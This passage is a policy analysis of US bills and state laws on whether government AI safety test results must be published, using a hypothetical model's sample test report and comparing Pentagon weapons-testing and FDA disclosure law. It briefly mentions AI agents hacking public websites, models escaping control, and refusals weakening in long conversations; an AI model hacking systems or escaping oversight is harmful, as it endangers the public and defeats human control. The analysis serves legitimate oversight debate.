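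| Status | Approved in committee, 25 June | Introduced | Discussion draft | Introduced |

Of the four bills, H.R. 8516 is the least harmful to someone planning a FOIA request because it would leave the present exemptions unchanged, and S. 3952 is the most harmful.

### The case for confidential and voluntary testing

The sponsors have said little in public about the confidentiality clauses, though they argue for cooperation with industry in general. Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) presents the Senate bill as a way to promote partnerships between government, business and universities. It also says the new version reflects President Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute. Trahan said the House draft would respond to AI's dangers "without smothering American innovation", according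 to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

Supporters have mostly asked for a stronger institute. Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) collects statements from five organisations, including a software trade association and groups that campaign for safer AI. Paul Lekas of the trade association complained that the UK institute had ten times the staff and funding. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said American leadership in AI would mean nothing if people could not trust the models. None of the five mentioned whether the public would see test results.

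A confidentiality clause still has a purpose, because a developer that fears exposure can stop taking part. Exemption 4 offers some reassurance, but the courts disagree about parts of it, and a company's lawyers would prefer a plain rule in a statute. The bar on regulatory use also encourages companies to take part, since few would volunteer evidence that an agency could later use against them.

This is a good argument for protecting part 5 of the sample report, but Exemption 4 already protects most of that part. Clause (e) adds protection for information that is not confidential or whose release would do no harm, which developers have less need to protect.

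It is also a weak argument for letting the institute keep its own scores private, because there is no evidence that any developer has withheld a model from the UK institute over its unflattering reports.

A better reason to leave the director some choice is that a full report on a dangerous model could help someone misuse it, and a badly written duty to publish might force the institute to release such a report. But H.R. 9363 gives the director far more discretion than this risk justifies, because it would let the director withhold even a harmless score for any reason or none.

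Critics in the safety movement have focused on other weaknesses. When the Great American AI Act draft came out, a safety group said it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hardly anyone seems to have objected publicly to the FOIA exemptions, perhaps because companies, safety groups and both parties all want the institute to survive, and a fight over disclosure could put the bill at risk.

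### The sample report under H.R. 9363

If H.R. 9363 were law, the director could put parts 1 to 4 of the report on Example-1 on the institute's website the day it was finished, after removing anything in part 4 that came from Company A. The director could publish part 5 only with the company's consent. If the White House wanted the report withheld and the director agreed, none of it would be published, as is the case now.

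A FOIA request would be the next step. The table covers a case where, as before, the report is unclassified and Example-1 is on sale, and where the testing agreement is not a CRADA, the type of research agreement under which joint results can stay secret for five years.

| Part of the report | Present law | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model name and dates | Release | Release |
| 2. Test methods | Release of most of it | The same, unless the company or an outside tester supplied the tasks |
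| 3. Scores | Release, perhaps only after a lawsuit | Probably the same, but NIST gains another argument |
| 4. Safeguard weakness | Uncertain | Uncertain, and harder to get where the text draws on what the company said |
| 5. Developer's details and comments | Withheld | Withheld, with no need to show that they are confidential |

The bill would change the arguments more than the likely results. To withhold the scores, NIST can currently argue only that a number its own staff produced reveals Company A's confidential business information. Under the bill, it could also argue that the number counts as information the company shared. If a judge agreed, NIST would not have to explain how release would harm anyone, because the harm test does not apply when another law forbids disclosure.

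Part 4 would be a little harder to obtain. The plain observation that refusals become less reliable in long conversations should still be released. But if Company A had mentioned the same problem to the testers, NIST could say that the observation came from the company, and the requester could not check who noticed it first.

The company's position would be much stronger before the launch on 6 April. It could refuse consent to the release of the model's name, and NIST would not need to prove that the name was commercial information.

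The bill would help requesters in two small ways. It would make testing American models a duty, so the institute would find it harder to say it had no report to release. It would also allow publication, so a developer that signed an agreement under it would find it harder to claim that the government had promised to keep the results secret. That would weaken an Exemption 4 claim, but only if the agreement itself contained no such promise.

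For part 5, the consent rule would let Company A choose which of its statements the public sees. It could agree to release its objection about the testers' spending on computing but keep its explanation of the filter private. If the director had published the scores, readers would have the company's answer to them, but not the details needed to judge whether the safeguard works.

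## Bills that would make testing or disclosure compulsory

H.R. 9363 and the other bills to put the US institute into law would still let developers refuse to have their models tested by it. Other proposals would make testing compulsory, or would make developers publish their own risk assessments. None would make the government publish its ordinary test results. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it would require the Commerce Secretary to publish any final order suspending a dangerous model and the reasons for it.

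Government findings could also become public indirectly, because a developer required by law to publish its risk assessments might have to include what a government tester found. California already has such a law, but its wording makes it easy for developers to leave the government's findings out.

### Compulsory testing by the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over material such as a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A developer that refused could not release its model in the United States and would face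 a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill is much less demanding about disclosure. The department would give each developer a formal report on the risks it had found. It would also send Congress a recommendation for permanent federal oversight within 360 days, with a summary of the test results, and update the recommendation every year. The summary would not have to name models, and the department would not have to publish its findings. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

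Company A would therefore get the full report on Example-1, and Congress might get a sentence or two about it. Anyone else would have to make a FOIA request. The bill does not appear to add a FOIA exemption, but it provides for classified testing, so the department could often rely on Exemption 1.

The department would probably do much of the work in its national laboratories, and private contractors run nearly all of them. It could then say it obtained the scores from a contractor, which would weaken the argument from the hearing-aid case.

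Compulsory testing removes the argument that publicity will drive developers away, because a developer that stopped supplying models for testing would lose the American market. Hawley and Blumenthal did not require publication, though they could have done so without much risk to the government's access.

In September 2026 the two senators urged congressional leaders to hold a vote on the bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In their letter, they cited AI agents that had hacked into public websites and systems, and argued that industry-led evaluations were "not enough". The article linked to the bill's text as introduced a year earlier, so the senators were probably still promoting the original version. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election. Congress does not appear to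 have voted on the bill since.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks for managing risk and reports assessing their models. They would also have had to hire licensed auditors, who would report to the US institute.

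In July the sponsors moved these duties into a separate bill, H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, names two more supporters from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license auditors, and it does not mention the institute.

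The duties would increase with the size of the developer:

- Any developer releasing a new frontier model would have to publish a report that includes its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
- A large developer would also have to publish its risk framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it was following it. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.
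- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would need a licensed assessor to judge at least every six months whether its precautions were adequate.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

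The developer would publish the licensed assessor's report within 30 days, with redactions limited to what was reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets and public safety. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad, but members of the public could not.

The assessors would be private organisations, so their conclusions would not be government findings, but they could still pass on a government finding. Company A would have to give its assessor any information reasonably necessary for the work, which could include the institute's draft report on Example-1. The assessor would then have to describe any weakness it identified. If it relied on the institute's finding about long conversations, a version of that finding would become public unless Company A could justify redacting it.

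A FOIA request for the redacted passages would probably fail, because clause 5(r) exempts assessment reports and supporting materials that reach the Under Secretary. The OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 requires new secrecy laws to cite Exemption 3, but this clause does not cite it. A court might apply the clause anyway, since Congress can depart from its earlier rule and its intention here is plain. The exemption should not cover NIST's own copy of a report just because an assessor attached another copy to the assessor's papers.

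The reports that developers would publish when releasing a model have no matching exemption. A developer that redacted a report would have to send the Under Secretary the complete version, which someone could then request under FOIA. Under the bill, a developer could redact a passage to protect public safety, for example one describing a safeguard weakness, but FOIA has no general exemption for public safety. To withhold the passage, the Commerce Department would have to show that it was classified or confidential business information.

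LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### The finding that the government would have to publish

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and could then issue a renewable final order lasting up to 90 days. The Secretary "shall publish" the final order, which would have to name the developer and the model and set out the factual basis for the decision.

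This is a duty to publish a government finding about a named American model. None of the bills that would put the institute into law contains such a duty. The Secretary could redact the order on much the same grounds as a developer could redact its own reports, but would have to explain each redaction.

The duty does not cover provisional orders, which is a serious gap. The FRONTIER Act would stop the government from using other laws to restrict a model, as it used export controls against Anthropic's in June, when its reason was an imminent catastrophic risk. But a provisional order could have covered that whole episode. The Secretary would have had to publish the reasons for lifting the order early, but not the order itself. If the Secretary had let it lapse, he or she would not have had to publish anything.

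It is also unclear whether the public would see the test results behind a final order. If the Secretary had published testing methods that bore on the decision, the department would have to apply them and attach a technical assessment to its written finding. The published order must include the written finding, so a requester could argue that it must include the attachment too. The department could reply that the clause on Congress lists the finding and the assessment separately, while the publication clause does not mention the assessment. A Secretary who had published no methods would not have to prepare an assessment.

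Congress would get more information than the public. Within three days of any emergency order, including a provisional one, the Secretary would have to send four congressional committees a copy of the order and any technical assessment, in unclassified form as far as practicable. The House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, is not one of the four.

None of this would help someone who wanted the report on Example-1. Neither solving 31 of 50 hacking tasks nor having a filter that weakens in long conversations would be likely to justify an emergency order. The government would have to explain itself only when it suspended a model, so it could withhold its findings on models that millions of people still use.

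### Could a developer have to report what the institute found?

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its two main requirements, according to Alston & Bird, are a published framework for managing catastrophic risk and transparency reports that cover matters such as third-party evaluations. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law also protects employees who report critical risks to the state attorney general (Faegre Drinker, 2025). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws.

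SB 53 requires large developers releasing a new model to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The FRONTIER Act lists almost the same items.

Suppose that Company A is large enough for both texts to apply. The institute sent it the draft report about ten days before Example-1's release, so the company knew the results when it wrote its own report. But both texts cover assessments that the developer's framework provides for. If Company A's framework says that government scientists will test each new model, the institute's results belong in the company's report. If the framework does not mention the institute, the company can say that the government ran the test for its own purposes.

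Company A writes the framework, so it can choose wording that suits it. The FRONTIER Act would require the framework to explain how the company uses a third party to assess its risks, but the company could pick a private firm.

The requirement to report on outside evaluators does not solve this, because it covers how much they were involved, not what they concluded. Company A could probably comply by writing that the US institute had tested Example-1 for almost three weeks before release.

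The rules against misleading statements are more useful. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a developer from knowingly conveying a false impression about anything its report has to cover. Company A would therefore take a legal risk if it described Example-1's refusals on chemical weapons as reliable after reading part 4 of the institute's report. Both texts excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, so it could argue that it disagreed with the institute's methods. Its safest course would be to say very little about refusals, so these rules are more likely to stop a company from contradicting a government finding than to make it publish one.

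Several other limits would apply even if a court read the reporting duty broadly:

- **Subject.** The score of 31 out of 50 would have to form part of an assessment of catastrophic risk. An ordinary measure of hacking skill might not.
- **Timing.** The report is due when the model is released. If the institute finds a weakness a month later, the developer does not need a new report until it releases another model or substantially changes this one.
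- **Limited releases.** Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that gave a model only to trusted partners, under confidentiality terms imposed for security reasons, could delay publishing its report until a wider release.
- **Classification.** Developers may redact a report to comply with federal law. A promise of secrecy in a testing agreement is not a law, but the government could classify the finding before the developer published it.
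- **Enforcement.** Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation. A journalist who suspected that a company had left out a government finding could not sue.

No court appears to have decided whether SB 53 covers a government test. Developers sometimes publish such results anyway. Anthropic's September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, published three months before SB 53 took effect, described the UK institute's testing. If a report today includes a similar passage, it is therefore hard to tell whether the law influenced it.

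The FRONTIER Act could replace SB 53, because it would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers to disclose the results of tests for catastrophic risk. California could argue that obligations already in force are not new, but a ban on enforcement suggests that Congress had existing laws in mind. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office about the June draft said the three states' laws would be "federalized". Replacing SB 53 with the federal act would slightly help someone seeking government findings. The wording on test results is much the same, but the federal duty would also apply to smaller developers, and the complete reports would go to an agency subject to FOIA.

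### The Senate disclosure measure and Anthropic's draft

On 24 September, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford put forward a transparency bill. According to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Like SB 53, the bill covers what companies disclose, so a government finding would become public only if a company had to include it in its disclosures.

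In an earlier letter, which the Office of Sen. Katie Britt published, the same four senators compared companies' reports on their models to nutrition labels. They argued that companies should keep monitoring their models and disclose new developments affecting security and user safety. A law written that way could cover a weakness that the institute reported to a developer after a model's release, which SB 53 probably does not cover.

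A House bill from March, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the FTC decide what developers must tell the public and what they must tell only the FTC. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) gives examples about training data, training methods and the collection of users' data, but none about government tests. Information that went only to the FTC could be hard to obtain, because existing law bars the agency from publishing companies' confidential commercial information.

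In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

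The court requirement could reveal a government finding, because the government would have to present its evidence and American court records are normally public. But either side could ask the judge to seal the sensitive parts, and the government would probably do so for evidence about weapons. As with an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, an ordinary test result would never reach that stage.

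| Proposal or law | Would the public see a government finding on a named model? | Would Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | No duty to publish | A summary of results, perhaps without names |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary tests | Only if a developer or assessor repeats it | No duty to report it |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Yes, in a final order, with redactions | Yes, within three days |
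| Senate disclosure measure | Only if developers have to repeat it | No reported duty |
| Anthropic's draft | Possibly, in court records | No reported duty |
| California's SB 53 | Only if a developer repeats it | Not applicable |

### Where the Senate negotiations stand

The most important Senate talks have been between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In mid-September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering a "duty of care" for AI developers, under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also let the government block models and override state AI laws.

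Exemption 4 would often protect a company's proof from disclosure because the material would be the company's own. A decision to block a model would rest more on the government's own conclusions. Public access to those conclusions would depend on a publication clause like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate calling for more, including binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, and asked Congress to let states go further. In the letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), they complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the models could do. They asked for "transparent" evaluations, but not specifically for the government to publish its own findings. One signatory was Consumer Reports, whose publisher had sued for the hearing-aid scores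 in the 1960s.

By then the talks had already run into disputes over how far the bill should go, as Gold (2026) described in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said any committee vote would have to come in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. No such vote appears to have taken place by early December.

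If Maria Cantwell takes over the committee in January, she is likely to want a stricter bill. Her October plan called for mandatory safety standards as well as continuous testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so she would still have to win over some Republicans, and Trump could veto whatever passed.

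## How to write a publication duty that would work

Congress already makes two agencies disclose their assessments of companies' products. The Pentagon's weapons testers must report every year on whether new weapons work, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must publish its reviews of the new drugs it approves. Both laws have made unwelcome findings about named products public, but both also have gaps that officials have used.

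### The weapons law and the drug law

Congress passed the weapons law, section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The law created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is known as DOT&E. The drug law is section 355(l) of Title 21.

| | Weapons | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The end of each fiscal year | Approval of a drug with a new active ingredient; for other drugs, the third FOIA request |
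| Deadline | 31 January | 48 hours after approval for the summary, unless it needs redaction; 30 days after the trigger for the full file |
| Content | A summary of the year's tests, any waivers of testing rules, and whatever comments the Director "considers appropriate" | The FDA's review documents, a summary of the reviewers' conclusions, the decision and the drug's labelling |
| Redaction | Congress must get a version that anyone may read | The FDA may remove anything that FOIA exempts |
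| Who can block release | The Defense Secretary can keep the report off the Pentagon's website on national security grounds | Nobody has a veto, but FDA officials decide what to redact |

Neither law lets the manufacturer stop publication, and both protect what the testers wrote from being changed. The armed services may comment on the weapons report, but the Director prints their comments as an appendix and can issue the report without them if they are late. At the FDA, nobody may alter a scientific review once it is final, not even the scientist who wrote it. The FDA's summary must record disagreements within the review team as well as with the company.

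The president can dismiss the Director of DOT&E but must tell both houses of Congress why. H.R. 9363 sets no such condition for the head of the US institute.

Section 139 requires a report to Congress but doesn't require its publication. The duty to put the report online comes from section 122a of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which is much looser. The Pentagon has to post reports "to the maximum extent practicable", and "on or after" the day Congress receives them, which sets no deadline. The duty doesn't cover reports that contain classified, proprietary or FOIA-exempt information, or anything else the Defense Secretary decides to withhold for national security. Read literally, this exemption could keep hundreds of pages offline because of one sentence. The law also sets no minimum time for keeping a report on the website.

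### How the weapons reports fared

The reports can be very specific. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has separate entries for individual weapons. The entry on the F-35 names Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney as the main contractors, and says the testers still doubt they have enough suitably equipped aircraft to test the fighter's upgrades.

Officials have tried several ways to keep such findings from a wide audience. For a time the Pentagon left the report off its public website, although reporters could get a printed copy. Tom Christie, who ran DOT&E from 2001 to 2005, said the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work", according to the Center for Public Integrity.

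In January 2022 DOT&E issued two versions of its report. Only Congress and government staff could read the fuller one, which DOT&E labelled "controlled unclassified information", meaning sensitive but not secret. Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs' performance, flaws* (2022) reported that the public version left out details on 22 programmes. For the Marine Corps' CH-53K helicopter, it left out everything about performance. The armed services had the final say over what to restrict about their own weapons. House Oversight Democrats (2022) complained to the Defense Secretary that the public version was "significantly watered down".

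The law had required only an "unclassified" version. In December 2022, Congress closed this gap by adding that the version must not need "safeguarding or dissemination controls". The next report, a month later, was a single public document. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023) quotes the new director as saying this complied with "both the spirit and letter" of the law.

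That rule covers only the annual report. DOT&E finished its most comprehensive evaluation of the F-35 in February 2024 and marked it classified (Capaccio, *F-35's capstone test report is stamped classified by Pentagon*). The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, then obtained a redacted copy under FOIA. That November, Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) reported that the copy described guns that did not shoot straight and unresolved concerns about cyber defences. Officials could have separated the secret parts from the rest at the start, but no law required them to.

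The next threat to DOT&E came in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that took its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Robert Behler, a former director, doubted that so few people could produce the annual report, according to CBS News. Its staff did produce it (DOT&E 2026), but it went to Congress on 13 March, 41 days late. By then the office had regained some posts. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 45 posts in January 2026.

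GAO also found that the number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had ended or merged with others. But if a weapon still in development is dropped from the list, DOT&E may have nothing to report about it.

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", according to POGO. On 17 August anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the site, and POGO made them available through its own page.

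In a letter of 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Both are senior Democrats on armed services subcommittees, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Like the Democrats who wrote about the US institute, they were in the minority and could not compel him to act.

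POGO argues that the removal appears to break the law. Its best argument rests on section 122a, because section 139 requires only that Congress receive an unrestricted version. But Hegseth could cite the national security exception. Section 122a's posting duty, in its present form, also covers only reports sent to Congress since late December 2013, about half of those affected.

The Pentagon may soon have another way to withhold such material, because it has proposed exempting all controlled unclassified information from FOIA. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) and other groups urged Congress in July to reject the proposal. The same month, the Pentagon stopped GAO from publishing a report on the F-35 by labelling the whole report controlled unclassified information, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026).

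### How the drug reviews fared

The FDA's duty takes effect when a drug is about to reach patients, which is when outsiders most need the findings. It can also reveal earlier failures. In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 letters it had sent companies to explain why it had rejected their drugs. Most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*) because the FDA had later approved the drugs and published the letters in the approval files.

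The duty to publish reviews does not apply to a drug that never wins approval. In autumn 2025 the FDA announced that it would fill this gap by publishing rejection letters as it sent them, but only as a matter of policy. It suspended the practice in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company filed a petition, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused*. The company complained that drugmakers had too little say and that the FDA had failed to redact some confidential details, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). The FDA released 14 more letters on 10 July, days after confirming the pause to Fierce Biotech.

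One petition had therefore interrupted a voluntary policy for nearly three months. The FDA could not have suspended its statutory duty to publish approval files so easily.

The FDA had justified the policy partly by citing Executive Order 14303, which told all agencies to release scientific conclusions that would affect important public policies or private decisions. The US institute's findings on a widely used model seem to fit that description. But the order covers only what an agency "reasonably assesses" will have such an effect, so NIST could decide that a finding does not qualify.

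Even under its statutory duty, the FDA's drug centre now publishes less than it did. When it approves a drug, it no longer routinely posts minutes of some meetings with companies, or certain correspondence. According to Citeline's *US FDA's Streamlined Drug Approval Packages Shine Less Light On Sponsor Interactions*, the centre said it was prioritising the most scientifically meaningful material. The law requires it to publish "documents generated by" the FDA "related to review of the application". Minutes written by FDA staff arguably qualify, but the wording is general enough for the centre to dispute that.

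### The parts of a working duty

The two laws, and the bills and orders on AI, suggest eight parts that a publication duty needs.

| Part | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A trigger that officials cannot avoid | Officials stop a report before it is final, as they may have done in the June 2026 halt |
| The model's name | The public gets only anonymous totals, as it could under S. 3952 |
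| Minimum content | Officials publish what they think "appropriate", the word in H.R. 9363's optional-publication clause |
| A deadline | The report comes out when it no longer matters, or never |
| A narrow redaction test | One sensitive passage keeps the whole report secret |
| An official who must justify omissions | The public gets one vague sentence, as with the 25 years of weapons reports |
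| No developer veto | The company decides which findings the public sees |
| Someone who can enforce it | A deadline passes and nothing happens |

Enforcement is the weakest part of both existing laws, because neither says who can sue. The Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on federal agencies, lets people ask a court to order an agency to do what a statute clearly requires, but they must first show that the agency's failure harmed them. A new law could expressly let anyone sue, though the Constitution would still require some harm. In a 1998 campaign finance case, the Supreme Court accepted that not getting information that a law makes public can count as harm.

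Good wording cannot replace staff. Section 139 says the Director "shall have sufficient professional staff", but the Director's office lost most of its posts. The US institute's budget is small, so a duty to publish long reports would give it a reason to test fewer models. A short list of required contents is safer. The law should also require the institute to run tests, as H.R. 9363 would.

### An illustrative clause

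The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any bill. "The Director" is the head of the US institute.

> (a) The Director shall publish on the institute's website a report on every evaluation of an AI model. The report is due 30 days after the last test or after the developer first supplies the model to a customer, whichever is later, but no more than one year after the institute first had access to the model. A version with reduced safeguards counts as the same model.
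>
> (b) The report shall name the developer and the model, give the dates of testing, describe the methods, state every score with the number of attempts, and describe any serious weakness in the safeguards.
>
> (c) The Director may omit only (1) properly classified information, (2) details that would give substantial practical help to someone trying to misuse a model, and (3) trade secrets and confidential technical information that the developer supplied. The Director shall mark each omission, publish a signed explanation of it and review it every 90 days.
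>
> (d) The developer may comment on a draft within ten days of receiving it. The Director shall publish the comments if the developer agrees. The Director does not need the agreement of the developer or of any other official to publish the report.
>
> (e) The Director shall send the complete report to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee by the same deadline.
>
> (f) Each January the Director shall publish a list of overdue reports and of developers that refused the institute access.
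>
> (g) Any person may ask a federal court to order the publication of a report or an omitted passage. The court shall decide for itself whether paragraph (c) allows the omission.
>
> (h) No testing agreement, and no other law on confidentiality, limits this duty.

Under paragraph (a), the deadline depends on the testing and the model's release, not on whether anyone has approved a report. The institute would have to publish even if officials told it to stop writing, and no FOIA request could force it to do that. The one-year limit covers models that never go on sale and tests that officials keep open to avoid the deadline.

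Paragraph (c) is deliberately narrower than the FDA's rule, which lets officials remove anything that FOIA exempts. Copying that rule would let NIST argue that a draft, or the choice of which results to include, was exempt as internal deliberation. Paragraph (h) stops NIST from relying on the law that can keep joint research results secret for five years. It also makes clear that staff will not be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act for publishing what the clause requires.

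The clause has two weak points. Officials could still classify a report, though a signed explanation would at least show that they had done so. The president could also dismiss the Director for publishing. Congress could require the president to explain the dismissal, as section 139 does, which would make it more embarrassing but not prevent it.

A British version could place the same duty on the minister responsible for the UK institute and let the Information Commissioner enforce it. It would need a clause stating that nothing in the act counts as a ban on disclosure under section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act. It might mainly affect results that the UK institute has withheld, such as those for named Google DeepMind models.

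### The sample report under the clause

The institute had access to Example-1 from 2 March. The clause would produce these dates:

- **20 March:** The institute runs its last test.
- **27 March:** It sends the draft to Company A, which has ten days to comment.
- **6 April:** Comments are due. Company A also releases the model, so the 30 days begin.
- **6 May:** The report must be on the website, and the two committees must have the complete version.
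- **7 May:** If the report is missing, anyone can go to court.
- **4 August:** The Director must review anything omitted on 6 May.

The public would get parts 1 and 3 in full, including the scores of 31 out of 50 and 3 out of 10. Part 2 would describe the hacking tasks and say that chemists had tried to obtain instructions for weapons. The Director could leave out the chemists' questions if they would help someone make a weapon.

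Part 4 would cause the most argument. If Company A had not yet fixed the weakness, it might ask the institute to withhold the statement that refusals become less reliable in long conversations. To do so, the Director would have to conclude that the statement gave substantial practical help, and sign an explanation. That conclusion would be hard to defend, because the report does not include the prompts that worked and anyone can try a long conversation. If the Director did omit the statement, customers would still see that the institute had found a weakness serious enough to withhold.

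Company A's explanation of its filter in part 5 would stay private. Its complaint about the testers' spending on computing would appear beside the scores if the company agreed.

### Would developers stop volunteering?

The most serious objection is that developers would stop giving the institute access. The two existing laws don't resolve this objection because, unlike AI developers, the companies they cover can't easily withdraw from testing. A drug company needs the FDA's approval, and a weapons maker wants the Pentagon's money.

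The record with AI is mildly encouraging. There is no public evidence that a developer has withheld a model from the UK institute because of its unflattering findings, though Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of testing for Mythos 5.1. Three more developers signed agreements with the US institute in May 2026, after it had published reports on American models and before officials told it to stop. OpenAI called for a stronger institute soon afterwards.

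But these companies were dealing with officials who could choose what to publish. A developer may hope to talk such officials out of including a damaging passage, and it would lose that chance if they had a duty to publish. A company can also ask for a stronger institute without asking that it be required to publish.

Lawyers for drug companies make a similar argument. Eva Temkin of Arnold & Porter said in June that publishing rejection letters immediately could hinder discussion between companies and the FDA, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*. But BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* quotes an observer whose impression is that companies now disclose more about their rejections. One company, Disc, published its own letter when it announced that the FDA had turned down its drug. Neither view is strong evidence about AI, since no one appears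 to have measured the effect of publication even for drugs.

Developers might well continue to take part but offer less. A company that expected publication might supply only the product it sells, and not a version with reduced safeguards. The institute would then learn less about what the model could do if someone got round its safeguards.

The clause reduces this risk by delaying publication until after release and protecting the company's explanations. It also discourages developers from withdrawing, because the Director would name those that refused access. In 2024, a British parliamentary committee suggested publishing a list of such developers. Congress could try the duty for two years and ask the institute to report any loss of access.

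If testing were compulsory, as under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, most of this objection would no longer apply. Companies might still give less helpful explanations, but they could not withhold the model in response to publication.

### Other objections

Publishing findings could help attackers. That is a good reason to redact a working attack, but not to withhold a score. Jake Taylor, the US institute's founding director, thought the benefits of openness outweighed this risk, and the UK institute has published findings on models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Compulsory testing would not answer this objection and might strengthen it, since the government would hold more results that could help attackers.

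Testers might also write more cautiously if they knew that customers and journalists would read their work, but the weapons reports suggest that this need not happen. DOT&E wrote its 2023 edition for the public and still reported that most soldiers who tested the Army's Microsoft goggles had at least one symptom, such as nausea or eyestrain. It also said that a hypersonic missile had "not yet demonstrated the required warfighting capability", as Breaking Defense noted.

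A required list of scores gives testers less room to soften a result, and Congress could add a ban on altering a final review, like the FDA's. Compulsory testing would also help, because testers would not need to keep the developer happy to get access to its next model.

Finally, test results go out of date quickly. A developer may update a model within weeks, and a report on the old version could make customers think the new one is better or worse than it is. The report should therefore give the exact version and the dates of testing. An annual report like the Pentagon's would be far too slow. The results of a weapon test from October 2024, the first month the latest report covers, could have taken 17 months to reach the public. Even with a 30-day deadline, some reports would describe models the developer had already changed. Compulsory testing would solve that problem only if the law also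 required a new test after each major change.
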